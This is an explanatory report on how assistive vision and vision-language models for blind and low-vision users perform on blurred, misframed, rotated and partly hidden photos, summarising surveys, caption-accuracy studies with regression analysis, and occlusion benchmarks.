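# Robustness of computer vision in assistive AI under occlusion, clutter, distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

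## What assistive vision systems do and how their robustness is measured

Assistive computer vision uses cameras and image-recognition models to help disabled people with everyday tasks. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people can point a phone or camera glasses at an object and hear what it is. Similar models warn of obstacles, guide feeding robots and help steer powered limbs and wheelchairs. Robustness is how well such a model maintains its performance when its input images differ from those its developers trained and tested it on.

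Until about ten years ago, this kind of help came mainly from people. Aira connects a caller to a trained interpreter, and Be My Eyes connects one to a sighted volunteer. AI has not replaced them. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 BLV users in March 2025 and found that 76.7% used AI tools and 50.0% used remote sighted helpers at least weekly to identify and understand products. The sample does not represent blind people in general, because it included only US residents who already used an AI tool regularly, and more than 80% had a degree. For reading a food label, 68.6% of respondents would mostly or always use AI alone, but 53.5% leaned towards a human when safety mattered most.

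### From the cupboard to the spoken answer

MustShareNews' *Not just a trendy accessory* opens with the example of a tin of baked beans and a tin of sardines, which feel the same in the hand. A blind cook could photograph one using Be My AI, the image-description tool in the Be My Eyes app. The phone sends the photo to Be My Eyes, which sends it to OpenAI. A model writes a description, and a screen reader or the app's own voice reads it aloud. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the cook can then ask a follow-up question, add a second photo or call a volunteer.

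Problems can start before the picture is taken. The cook may not know whether the label is in the shot, whether the tin is too close, or whether the camera is pointing at the ceiling. Smartmania's *Gemini a asistované vidění* describes this difficulty. The label may face the palm, or a thumb may cover the word the cook needs. A moving hand can blur the picture, and a dark kitchen can leave it dim. Be My AI switches on the flash automatically in low light, but this may put glare on a shiny tin. The network mostly adds delay, but Garg and colleagues cite earlier research in which users mistook a slow system for an inaccurate one.

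The model's training images may include few or no tins of this brand, so it may return a similar product from those images instead. A correct label such as "beans" is still little use to a cook choosing between kinds of beans. Survey respondents rated accurate captions that lack critical information as the most frequent error. Long answers can also obscure the detail a user needs. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers in place of the specific information they needed.

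If a photo is out of focus or off-centre, Be My AI is supposed to ask for another. Retakes are normal across these tools. In the survey, 62.8% of respondents needed two or three photos, and for 47.7% the whole process took two to four minutes.

### The tools and the models behind them

Be My AI was the most widely used tool for products (76.7% of respondents), followed by Microsoft's Seeing AI (69.8%), ChatGPT (38.4%), Ray-Ban Meta glasses (29.1%) and Google's Lookout (11.6%). It is harder than it should be to establish which model each tool runs. Be My Eyes, for example, credits OpenAI's multimodal GPT model in *Be My AI Image to text assistance* but does not give the version.

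The Seeing AI app contains more than one system. Microsoft's December 2023 post *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* describes a brief summary of each photo and a richer description available through a "more info" button. The American Foundation for the Blind identified GPT-4 as the model that produces the richer description. Beebom's 2024 review found that the app worked offline except for scene description and document reading, so its other functions presumably run on smaller models on the phone. A test of a GPT-4-class model is therefore relevant to the richer description and little else in the app.

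Google says Lookout uses "AI-powered computer vision" but does not name the model. It does name Gemini, its general-purpose model, as the one that answers questions about images in Android's screen reader, in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* (May 2025). On 1 October 2026, Google added Guided Vision to Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that Guided Vision describes the camera view in real time and tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. Google trained the feature with Aira and warns users not to rely on it for navigation or obstacle detection, according to Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*.

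Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses run Meta AI, and a wearer can link them to the Be My Eyes app, as Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *نظارات الذكاء الاصطناعي تغيّر حياة المكفوفين* explains. In 2025, Garg and colleagues traced the Ray-Ban glasses to a version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and placed Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT-4 class. A vendor can replace the model without renaming the app, so a test score applies to the model in use at the time of the test, and only loosely to the product. People also combine tools. CBS News' *AI-powered glasses help blind people run races, navigate cities and gain independence* describes a New York trainer who uses Be My Eyes and Seeing AI alongside smart glasses and insists that none of this replaces a cane or a guide dog.

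### Tasks and model types

Researchers divide the work into tasks. Classification assigns one label, such as "tin", to a whole picture. Detection draws a labelled box around each object, which separates the tin from the mug beside it. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to each object, so that a feeding robot can locate the boundary between the food and the plate. Captioning describes the picture in a sentence, without a question from the user. Visual question answering (VQA) answers a question about a picture, such as "is this the sardines?"

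Convolutional networks, which are older than vision transformers, slide small learned filters across the image. Early layers respond to edges and textures a few pixels wide, and later layers combine those responses into parts and then whole objects. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and, at each layer, let every patch draw information from every other patch, however far apart. In principle, that could help when a hand covers the middle of an object.

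In their classic form, both designs choose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does not need one. It uses one network for images and another for text. Training on captioned images moves matching pairs closer together in a shared space and mismatched pairs farther apart. To classify a photo, a developer writes candidate labels ("a photo of a tin of sardines", "a photo of a tin of beans") and picks the one nearest to the image in that space. This is called zero-shot recognition because it needs no example photos of the class; few-shot recognition uses a handful.

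A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Newer assistive tools depend on these models. Typically, an image network, often one trained like CLIP, passes its output to a large language model, which writes the caption or answer one word-piece at a time. Because the language model has learned which words usually go together, it can still produce a plausible answer, such as a brand name, when the image doesn't show enough to determine the answer.

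### Kinds of failure

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Another object, a hand or a finger over the lens hides part of the target | A thumb lies across the word "sardines" |
| Clutter | Other objects surround the target and compete with it, whether or not they cover it | The black pepper stands in full view in a crammed spice cupboard |
| Framing error | Part or all of the target lies outside the picture | The right half of the label is beyond the edge |
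| Corruption | A loss of image quality, natural or added by software | The hand moved, and the small print is a smear |
| Distribution shift | A systematic difference between the training images and those in use | The object is a liquid level indicator, a gadget that signals when a cup is nearly full and that web photos rarely show |
| Adversarial perturbation | A change to an image or scene chosen to make a model err | Somebody has stuck a printed pattern on the tin, tuned until a model names the wrong product |

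*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model answered "measuring cup" when shown a video of a level indicator.

These categories overlap, so counts of each depend on how a research team defined them. A thumb over the label and a label that extends beyond the edge of the photo can hide the same letters from the model, but the cook fixes the first by shifting their grip and the second by panning the phone. Clutter in a cupboard is also occlusion when one jar stands in front of another. Distribution shift differs from a smear or a thumb because it is a relation between two sets of images. A blurred photo is always corrupted, but it is shifted only if the training set held few photos like it. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing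 World*, treat natural corruption and adversarial perturbation as two sources of shift, and note that several kinds of corruption can act at once.

An adversarial perturbation may look like occlusion, clutter or distribution shift. For example, a sticker used in an attack can hide part of a label, as an ordinary object might. But a person or a search procedure selected the perturbation because it causes an error, so how often such a pattern occurs by chance is a poor guide to the risk.

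Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between a model's errors in training and in testing, and they accept that a model that does badly in both still counts as robust. The definition is coherent, but an app that misidentifies tins in every light doesn't help a cook, so a drop in accuracy means little unless the starting accuracy is also known.

### Gaps, odds and the effect of one flaw

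The measured accuracy of free-text answers depends a good deal on the rule for what counts as correct. The usual VQA score gives full credit to an answer that at least three of ten human annotators also gave. Karamolegkou and colleagues show a book cover for which nine annotators wrote "dog years" and one wrote "dog years: memoir". The fuller title would earn about a third of the credit. Many caption scores measure overlap with a reference text, so a caption that says "tinned peaches" instead of "tinned pears" has only one word wrong. Garg and colleagues object that under such scores a caption can look reasonable while containing a serious error.

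Given a rule, the plainest measure of a drop is the accuracy gap, the difference in percentage points between two sets of images. When Garg and colleagues tested four VLMs on product photos taken by blind people, GPT-4.1 was right on 98.5% of the clean photos and 74.9% of the flawed ones, a gap of 23.6 points. In terms of errors, it went from one wrong caption in 66 to one in four. (Effective robustness, a related measure, is the accuracy under shift that a model has beyond what its standard accuracy predicts.)

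A gap compares two piles of photos, and many photos in the bad pile have several flaws at once. To separate the flaws, researchers can fit a logistic regression, which works in odds. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and the regression treats them as a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × blur + *b*₂ × framing + *b*₃ × rotation + …

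Each flaw is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The presence of a flaw with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by e^*b*, a change of 100 × (e^*b* − 1) per cent.

For a clean photo without a rounded label or a large panel of text, the regression by Garg and colleagues gives GPT-4.1 log-odds of 3.64, which is equivalent to odds of about 38 to 1, or a predicted accuracy of 97.4%. The blur coefficient is −2.14, which reduces the odds by 88.3%, to about 4.5 to 1. Predicted accuracy falls by 15.7 percentage points, to 81.7%. This drop in accuracy is the marginal effect of blur, meaning the change in probability when one flaw appears and everything else stays fixed.

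The number of percentage points lost to blur depends on the model's starting probability. For Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same calculation starts at 86.0% and ends at 50.5%, a loss of 35.5 points. Blur reduces Molmo's odds by 83.4%, slightly less than it reduces GPT-4.1's, and the regression finds no statistically significant difference between these two effects. The curve that converts log-odds into probability is nearly flat close to 100% and steep in the middle, so a similar reduction in odds can take far fewer points from a strong model than from a weaker one, and the loss in points is what matters to the person holding the tin.

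When two flaws occur together, the regression adds an interaction term for that pair to the sum of their coefficients. Blur alone lowers the log-odds by 2.14 and a framing error alone by 1.86, but their interaction term is +1.19, so together they lower the log-odds by 2.81.

### Errors the user cannot see

Applying an average score to a given user assumes that the test photos are a fair sample of what that user will photograph. GPT-4.1 scores 84.1% on the clean and flawed photos in that dataset combined, but the figure depends on how many photos of each kind the researchers kept. Some survey respondents had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady. Most of the photos such a person takes may be flawed, in which case the combined figure overstates how well the model would work for them.

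The average also counts every error equally. One respondent told Garg and colleagues that a tool had identified tinned pears as tinned peaches, and the respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches. Another tool identified green beans as spark plugs. A person holding the tin will immediately doubt that it contains spark plugs, but its weight and shape give no reason to doubt the peaches. A sighted shopper would catch either error by glancing at the label.

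More than half of the respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey rarely or never verified product captions with a sighted person. The paper also cites an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which BLV participants caught only half of a recogniser's mistakes on common foods, even with repeated attempts. Because respondents can report only the errors they discovered, the survey's ratings of how often errors occur leave out the errors they missed. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey of 106 visually impaired people, inaccuracy was a major complaint, and many said they struggled to verify the system's output.

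Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on Be My AI for medicines or dosages, yet more than 45% of respondents to the 2025 survey said they would mostly or always rely on AI to read a medication label. Others are more cautious. One participant in research by the American Foundation for the Blind appreciated the detailed descriptions but would not depend on them for crucial tasks. An accuracy score alone gives such a person little help in deciding when to rely on a system, because it counts refusals and wrong answers alike. A system that declines to answer a fifth of the time and one that names the wrong product a fifth of the time can both score 80%.

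## Blur, framing, rotation and lighting in photographs taken by blind people

Blind people cannot see whether a photo has come out badly, so a vision model often receives photos that a sighted photographer would have deleted and retaken. Much of the evidence about these photos comes from VizWiz, a phone app through which blind people sent pictures to remote sighted workers, usually with a question. Researchers have since turned the pictures into several public datasets.

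### What each flaw does to a label

Blur spreads the light from each point on a label over neighbouring points. Strokes thinner than the spread merge, so fine print disappears while a brand name in large letters may stay legible. In an example from Garg and colleagues, Llama 3.2 90B captioned a blurred photograph of a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets. It recognised "Lemon Head" and candy but left out "Chewy" and "& Friends". Users often want the small print because it distinguishes one flavour or strength from another.

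A framing error cuts words off at the edge of the photo, though the rest may be sharp. The model has to infer the missing text from the colours, the remaining letters and the products in its training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both correctly identified a bag of Tide Pods when only "Tid" and "DS" were visible. When a photo of a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero left out the word "Sprite", GPT-4.1's caption named Dr Pepper and the other three models' captions named Pepsi. All four captions were fluent and specific, so a listener could not tell from them that the brand was a guess.

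Rotation removes nothing from the image, but it puts the letters at an angle that is unusual for models. In *ROSA*, Maina, Ivetta and colleagues (2025) investigated why blind people's photos contain so much rotated text. They blindfolded eight people with visual impairments, placed packages in front of them at four angles and asked whether the writing faced the right way. Many packages feel the same at several angles, so people often can't tell by touch. In a sample of 1,270 VizWiz photos with questions that required reading text, nearly 20% contained misoriented text. Such text lowered the tested models' accuracy by about 7.7 points on average.

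Rotating the whole photo does not always help. On one spice container, the word "spice" is upside down and "cilantro" runs vertically, so no single rotation makes both upright. Models may also fail to detect that a photo is rotated. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and even this four-way choice was difficult for the frontier models of the time.

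Bad exposure reduces the contrast between ink and packaging. In a dark photo, both are nearly black, and random noise from the camera sensor can be as large as the few brightness levels between them. In an overexposed photo, both reach the sensor's maximum value, so adjusting the brightness later cannot recover the letters.

### How often each flaw occurs

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, hired crowdworkers to label 39,181 VizWiz photos. Five workers each described the photo in a sentence or marked it unrecognisable, then ticked every flaw they saw. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

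| Flaw | What the workers looked for | Share of all photos | Unrecognisable, among photos with this flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Parts of necessary items are missing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | The image is blurry | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | The image needs turning for proper viewing | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | The image is underexposed | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | The image is overexposed | 5.3% | just over 40% |
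| Obstruction | A finger over the lens or another unintended object obscures the scene | 3.6% | just over 40% |

The last column's figures for blur and framing follow from Bayes' rule. For blur, 14.8% of all photos are unrecognisable, 71.0% of those are blurry, and 41.0% of all photos are blurry, so the share of blurry photos that are unrecognisable is 0.710 × 0.148 / 0.410, or about 26%.

The paper reports that 51.6% of photos have at least one flaw, which is lower than the share it reports for framing errors. This is possible because a photo gets every label that at least two of the five workers choose. If two workers tick "no issues" and the other three tick framing, the photo gets both labels and is left out of the 51.6%.

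Framing and blur are by far the most common problems. Bad lighting and obstruction are rare, but a photo with either is much more likely to be unrecognisable than one with poor framing or blur. Rotation hardly troubled the workers, who could tilt their heads or use a button to turn the picture.

Of the photos, 0.53% were both too dark and too bright, compared with about 0.3% expected if the two flaws were unrelated. Chiu and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to phones that automatically turn on the flash in dim rooms. The photo then shows a bright spot in dark surroundings, and the photographer may not know that the flash went off.

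### Four models and 1,859 product photos

These labels record what people could recognise. To test models, Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 of the photos and kept those that contained text and that at least three of the five workers had managed to caption. From these they selected a good group, in which at least four workers agreed that each photo had no flaw, and a flawed group, in which at least four agreed on a particular flaw. They removed photos showing no product or more than one, as well as photos of banknotes, books, clothes and other things they could not easily verify. This left 729 good photos and 1,130 flawed ones. Blind people took all of them, so other differences between blind and sighted photographers do not affect the comparison.

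The researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo (for example, kidney beans, Great Value, light red). GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B then captioned every photo, producing 7,436 captions. Four researchers checked the captions by hand without seeing the models' names or the flaw labels. They allowed small spelling mistakes, but failed a caption if it missed one of the recorded details or made a serious error elsewhere, such as describing 12 ounces as a 12-pack. In a trial on 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

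The prompt instructed the models to give the brand and variety, and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. An app that can request another photo might therefore give fewer wrong answers than these results imply. Despite the prompt, GPT-4.1 hedged at least once, describing a blurred Yoplait yogurt as an aluminium can whose brand was not identifiable.

| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
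| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Another single flaw | 12 | 91.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| All single-flaw photos | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
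| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Other combinations | 75 | 70.7% | 60.0% | 29.3% | 32.0% |
| All photos with several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The two proprietary models each lost about 24 points on flawed photos, while Llama lost 42 and Molmo 51. On good photos the four were within 13 points of each other, so a test on good photos alone would not have shown most of the difference between them. The researchers ran Llama and Molmo in a compressed 4-bit form to fit their hardware. This may have reduced their accuracy, though earlier work suggests the loss is marginal.

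Rotation was the mildest of the three main flaws for GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama, and the worst for Molmo. The rotation row has only 55 photos, so one photo changes a score by nearly two percentage points, but separate regressions for each model show the same pattern. Rotation cut Molmo's odds of a correct caption by 91.5%, more than blur or framing did. The most damaging flaw was blur for GPT-4.1 (a 93.8% reduction) and Llama (84.3%), and framing for Gemini (84.8%).

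All four models did well on good photos of similar products, so unfamiliar products can't explain most of the drop in performance. Garg and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models were trained on sharp images and never learned to handle blurred ones.

A large panel of text on the package, such as a nutrition table, cut the odds of a correct caption by 43.5% when the photo had no flaw. The researchers think that models focus on the text and neglect the design. Molmo, for instance, read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. In misframed photos, a text panel instead raised the odds by about a third, presumably because it can identify a product whose name is out of view.

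### Why two flaws do not simply add up

The pooled regression, which covers all four models, can show how the flaws combine. In the earlier calculation for GPT-4.1 and a product with no text panel or rounded label, blur alone lowered the predicted accuracy from 97.4% to 81.7%. Adding a framing error brings the log-odds to 3.64 − 2.14 − 1.86 + 1.19 = 0.83, which is a predicted accuracy of 69.6%. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) uses a similar analysis to estimate the effect of each flaw on CLIP.

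Without the interaction term of +1.19, the sum would be −0.36 and the predicted accuracy about 41%. GPT-4.1 was right on 71.1% of the photos with blur and a framing error, so the term is needed to bring the prediction close to the observed accuracy.

The most likely reason is that two flaws often destroy the same information. If the line that says "light red" is outside the picture, blur has no further effect on it. A second flaw also can't make an already wrong caption any more wrong. Garg and colleagues say that once a photo has lost enough information, the models struggle regardless of further damage.

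Part of the interaction may come from the choice of photos. A photo with two flaws entered the dataset only if people could still identify the product. Those that passed probably show larger lettering or more familiar packaging than average, which would make the second flaw look less harmful than it is.

The raw counts show a similar pattern for blur and framing. Blur alone lowered GPT-4.1's score by 20.2 points and poor framing alone by 14.9, but together they lowered it by 27.4, less than the sum of 35.1. Blur and rotation together lowered it by 41.2 points, more than the 29.6 expected from adding their separate losses of 20.2 and 9.4. Perhaps GPT-4.1 can handle text that is only blurred or only rotated, but struggles when it is both. However, only 75 photos had this combination, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on photos with all three flaws, so the exact figure is uncertain.

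Averages also don't show that a slight change in framing can change a model's answer. The dataset includes two nearly identical photos of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, both blurred and rotated 90 degrees. In one, the edge of the picture cuts the "M" in half, and all four models failed. Llama and Molmo called it "Aucinex", while GPT-4.1 and Gemini got the brand but missed "maximum strength". After the photographer moved the camera slightly, the whole "M" was in view, and three of the four models got everything right.

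### What the choice of photos leaves out

The dataset contains only photos that people could identify. While recording the product details, the researchers dropped any photo they could not agree on, and the flawed group shrank from 1,696 photos to 1,130. The dropped photos are presumably harder than the rest, so GPT-4.1's accuracy on everything a blind person photographs would be lower than 74.9%.

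Comparing only the extremes, by contrast, widens the gap. Photos of middling quality, where two or three workers saw a flaw and the others did not, mostly fell into neither group. The 23.6-point gap is therefore between clearly good and clearly bad photos, and a typical photo may well lie somewhere between them. The two groups also show different products, since nobody photographed the same product both well and badly for the test. The regression adjusts for round labels and text panels, but not for other differences such as how obscure a brand is.

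Each photo shows one product, so the study doesn't cover crowded shelves or full cupboards. Obstruction and bad lighting were too rare to include in the regression, so the study provides little evidence about two of the problems that most often made photos unrecognisable to the crowdworkers. The regression treats each flaw as either present or absent, so a faint smear and an unreadable label both count as blur, and the coefficient is an average over the two. Most of the products came from the United States, and the researchers expect worse results on packaging from countries where people don't speak English.

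### Later models

OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since this test, but no one seems to have published results for them on these product photos. The closest results come from diagrams and charts that researchers altered with software to add flaws.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 170 diagrams to transcribe. The model got 167 exactly right when the images were clean, 165 under mild blur and 167 under stronger blur. A second run on the clean images scored 170, so differences of two or three diagrams mean little. Saving the diagrams as JPEG files at quality 30 did more damage than blur, reducing the score to 153.

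*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Rotation still lowered their quality scores by 19.4 points on average, while low contrast lowered them by 4 to 7 and noise made almost no difference. Blur mattered more when the model could not infer the blurred content from the rest of the figure. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 on clean figures, 88.9 when it could infer the blurred content, and 81.7 when it could not. The Tide and Sprite photos show the same difference in a kitchen.

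Newer models plausibly read blurred packaging better than GPT-4.1 did, but these results don't show by how much. Software applies the same blur to a whole diagram, whereas a shaken photo of a crumpled packet may combine motion blur, glare and a missing corner. Chiu and colleagues found in 2020 that five existing tools for scoring image quality could not separate recognisable VizWiz photos from unrecognisable ones. They thought one reason might be the difference between artificial and natural distortions.

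### The errors users meet

The 86 survey respondents rated how often they encountered the results of such failures, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). They rated accurate captions that lacked critical information highest, at 3.82, followed by partly correct captions (3.32), inaccurate ones (3.24), captions with extra wrong details (3.01) and completely invented ones (2.66). One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick and heard everything on the packaging except the name of the colour. Another could not find out whether a packet held pork chops or neck bones.

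This is roughly what one would expect if fine print disappears first, although the survey cannot establish the cause of any particular error. Other errors look more like guesses from partial evidence, as when tools identified garlic powder as turmeric and frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. One person became suspicious of a medicine's label only because the prescription was taking too long to finish, and rang the pharmacy to check.

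*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in daily use. In this diary study, 20 blind or low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that ran GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1. The app's initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg. Participants still rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

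The survey and caption test results seem to conflict on round packages. Respondents complained that tools did not read all the instructions on eye-drop bottles and that they had to keep turning a can to piece the text together. In the test, a rounded label alone made no significant difference. But the tasks were different. A model can often name a product from the part of the label that faces the camera, while the instructions continue around the back. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

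### Why a second photo is hard to get right

Of the respondents who answered the question, 67.1% said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. They had a fair idea of what generally goes wrong. They rated the effect on captions at 3.54 out of 4 for framing, 3.50 for blur and 3.13 for rotation, though 15 were unsure about rotation.

Knowing what went wrong in a particular photo is much harder. When a tool rejected a photo, respondents were on average between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident that they knew why, and only six were very or extremely confident. They rated the tools' help in assessing flaws at 2.75 out of 4 for framing, 2.74 for blur and only 2.12 for the position of their own hand. Of the 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 had good experiences with it. Others found that it reported a bad photo without explaining how to improve it. One respondent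 told developers that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", pointing out that many users have been blind since birth.

Seeing AI beeps to help a user bring an object or barcode into view. It drew 14 positive comments and 27 negative or mixed ones. Some people found it hard to make small adjustments while holding a hand steady, and the beeps could steer users towards fitting the whole object into the picture when they wanted to read only a small part of it. Even good instructions may not be enough for people with other disabilities, some of whom described difficulty angling the camera or having to control their breathing to avoid blur.

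Each flaw also needs a different correction. A user can correct blur by holding the camera steadier, a framing error by changing the distance or angle, rotation by turning the packet, and darkness by turning on a lamp. Someone who mistakes a framing error for blur may hold the camera still and take a sharp photo that still cuts off half the label.

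## Occlusion: recognising objects that are partly hidden

When a thumb covers part of the word "sardines", a model has to handle the missing letters as well as the added skin, nail and sharp edge where the thumb meets the label.

### Four ways to hide a label

A jar may stand in front of the tin, the hand holding it may cover part of it, or a finger may lie across the lens. A solid object also hides part of itself, since a camera in front of a round tin cannot record its back.

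A finger over the lens is the one kind of occlusion that arises mainly because the photographer cannot see the viewfinder. A sighted photographer notices the dark patch and moves the finger. The finger is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blur without a clear edge, and it can cover anything from a corner to the whole frame. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which introduced the first public vision dataset from blind people, lists it among the reasons blind people cannot verify that a photo shows what they are asking about.

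The other three happen to everyone, but a sighted person can see on the screen when a hand covers the brand name. A blind person can feel where their fingers are on the tin but may not know where the print is or whether a jar on the shelf blocks the camera's view.

### What a covered part does to the evidence

An image classifier turns a picture into features, which are numbers that indicate the presence of things such as letter shapes, a drawing of a fish or a ring pull. It uses these features to score each possible label. When a thumb covers the fish on a tin of sardines, the fish features disappear and the score for "tin of sardines" falls. The scores for other tins fall less because the ring pull and metal rim are still visible. The model may therefore still recognise the object as a tin but fail to identify its contents.

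The thumb also produces features, which a standard classifier doesn't separate from those of the object, so they can raise the score of a wrong label. The edge of the thumb creates a false outline. For example, a hand around the middle of a tin may leave two short metal shapes in view, neither with the proportions of a tin.

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separated the effect of hiding an object's features from the effect of adding the occluder's features. They covered photos of 196 kinds of car with irregular masks filled with plain grey or with smoke, foliage or rubble cut out of real photos. Grey and foliage masks of the same shape hide the same pixels, so any difference in accuracy comes from the filling. A vision transformer trained only on unobstructed cars was less accurate with foliage and rubble than with smoke or grey. In attention maps, the model's attention stayed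 on the visible parts of the car when the mask was grey, but often moved to the mask when it was filled with foliage or rubble.

The edges added by whatever hides an object also seem to matter, at least for older networks. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition models*, a conference poster by King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), tested models on 80 objects, each about a quarter covered by horizontal lines. Convolutional networks such as ResNet did significantly better when the lines blended in with the object or the background than when they were black. A likely reason is that black lines add strong edges. Transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, did about equally well with either kind of line.

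### Convolutional networks, transformers and models built from parts

When a thumb covers part of an image, it alters every later feature in a convolutional network that draws on the covered region, but a vision transformer can in principle give the covered patches little weight. Naseer and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) by removing patches from photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. Their transformers divided each photo into a 14 × 14 grid, so removing 100 of the 196 patches erased 51% of the image. The transformers held up better than the convolutional ResNet-50 and tolerated losses from both the foreground and the background. However, the removed areas lined up with the grid, so every patch was either intact or empty, whereas a real thumb would cover some patches only partly.

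CompositionalNets deal with the occluder explicitly. They keep the convolutional layers but replace the final classification layer with a model of parts, as *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes. For each class, this model stores which parts tend to appear at which positions. At every position in the image, it compares two explanations for the feature found there: the part that the class predicts, or an occluder. In simplified form, the score for a class *y* is

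score(*y*) = Σᵢ log max{(1 − *q*) × *p*(*f*ᵢ | part of *y* expected at *i*), *q* × *p*(*f*ᵢ | occluder)}

where *f*ᵢ is the feature at position *i* and *q* is the assumed probability that something covers that position. Each visible part votes for the classes it fits. Where the thumb lies, the occluder should be the better explanation for every class. Its value is the same for all of them, so the covered position has no effect on which class comes first. The positions that the model assigns to an occluder also form a map of what is in the way.

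An early version of CompositionalNets classified partly hidden objects well but located the occluders poorly, which *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (2019) aimed to fix. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that standard convolutional networks remained unreliable on real occlusion even after training on heavily occluded images, and that CompositionalNets did better. The longer version of that paper notes that classification benefits from features that stay the same when something covers the object, while locating the occluder requires features that change.

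### Real occluders in the IRUO benchmark

Many early comparisons used images of vehicles to test networks that were already old. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, built a broader test called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO). They cropped objects from videos labelled with how much of each object is hidden. IRUO has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, many of them animals, at three levels of occlusion: nothing hidden, up to half hidden and more than half hidden.

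For artificial occlusion, the researchers covered parts of the unobstructed images with objects cut from other photos or with boxes filled with white, black, random noise or zebra stripes. They tested 14 versions of seven architectures, some of which used extra training methods. Every model started with ImageNet training and then learned the IRUO classes from unobstructed images only. The table gives the accuracy of the seven basic versions.

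| Model | Type | Nothing hidden | Real, up to half | Real, more than half | Black boxes, up to half | Black boxes, more than half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 86.2% | 74.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 77.7% | 57.4% |
| ViT | Transformer | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 25.8% |
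| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 70.7% | 51.8% |
| CompositionalNet | Part-based | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% | 64.6% | 46.4% |

With real occluders, every model lost 13 to 16 points at the lower level of occlusion and 29 to 35 at the higher level. The models' ranking hardly changed between levels. Swin was best under occlusion because it was already the best classifier on unoccluded images, and no model showed effective robustness to occlusion.

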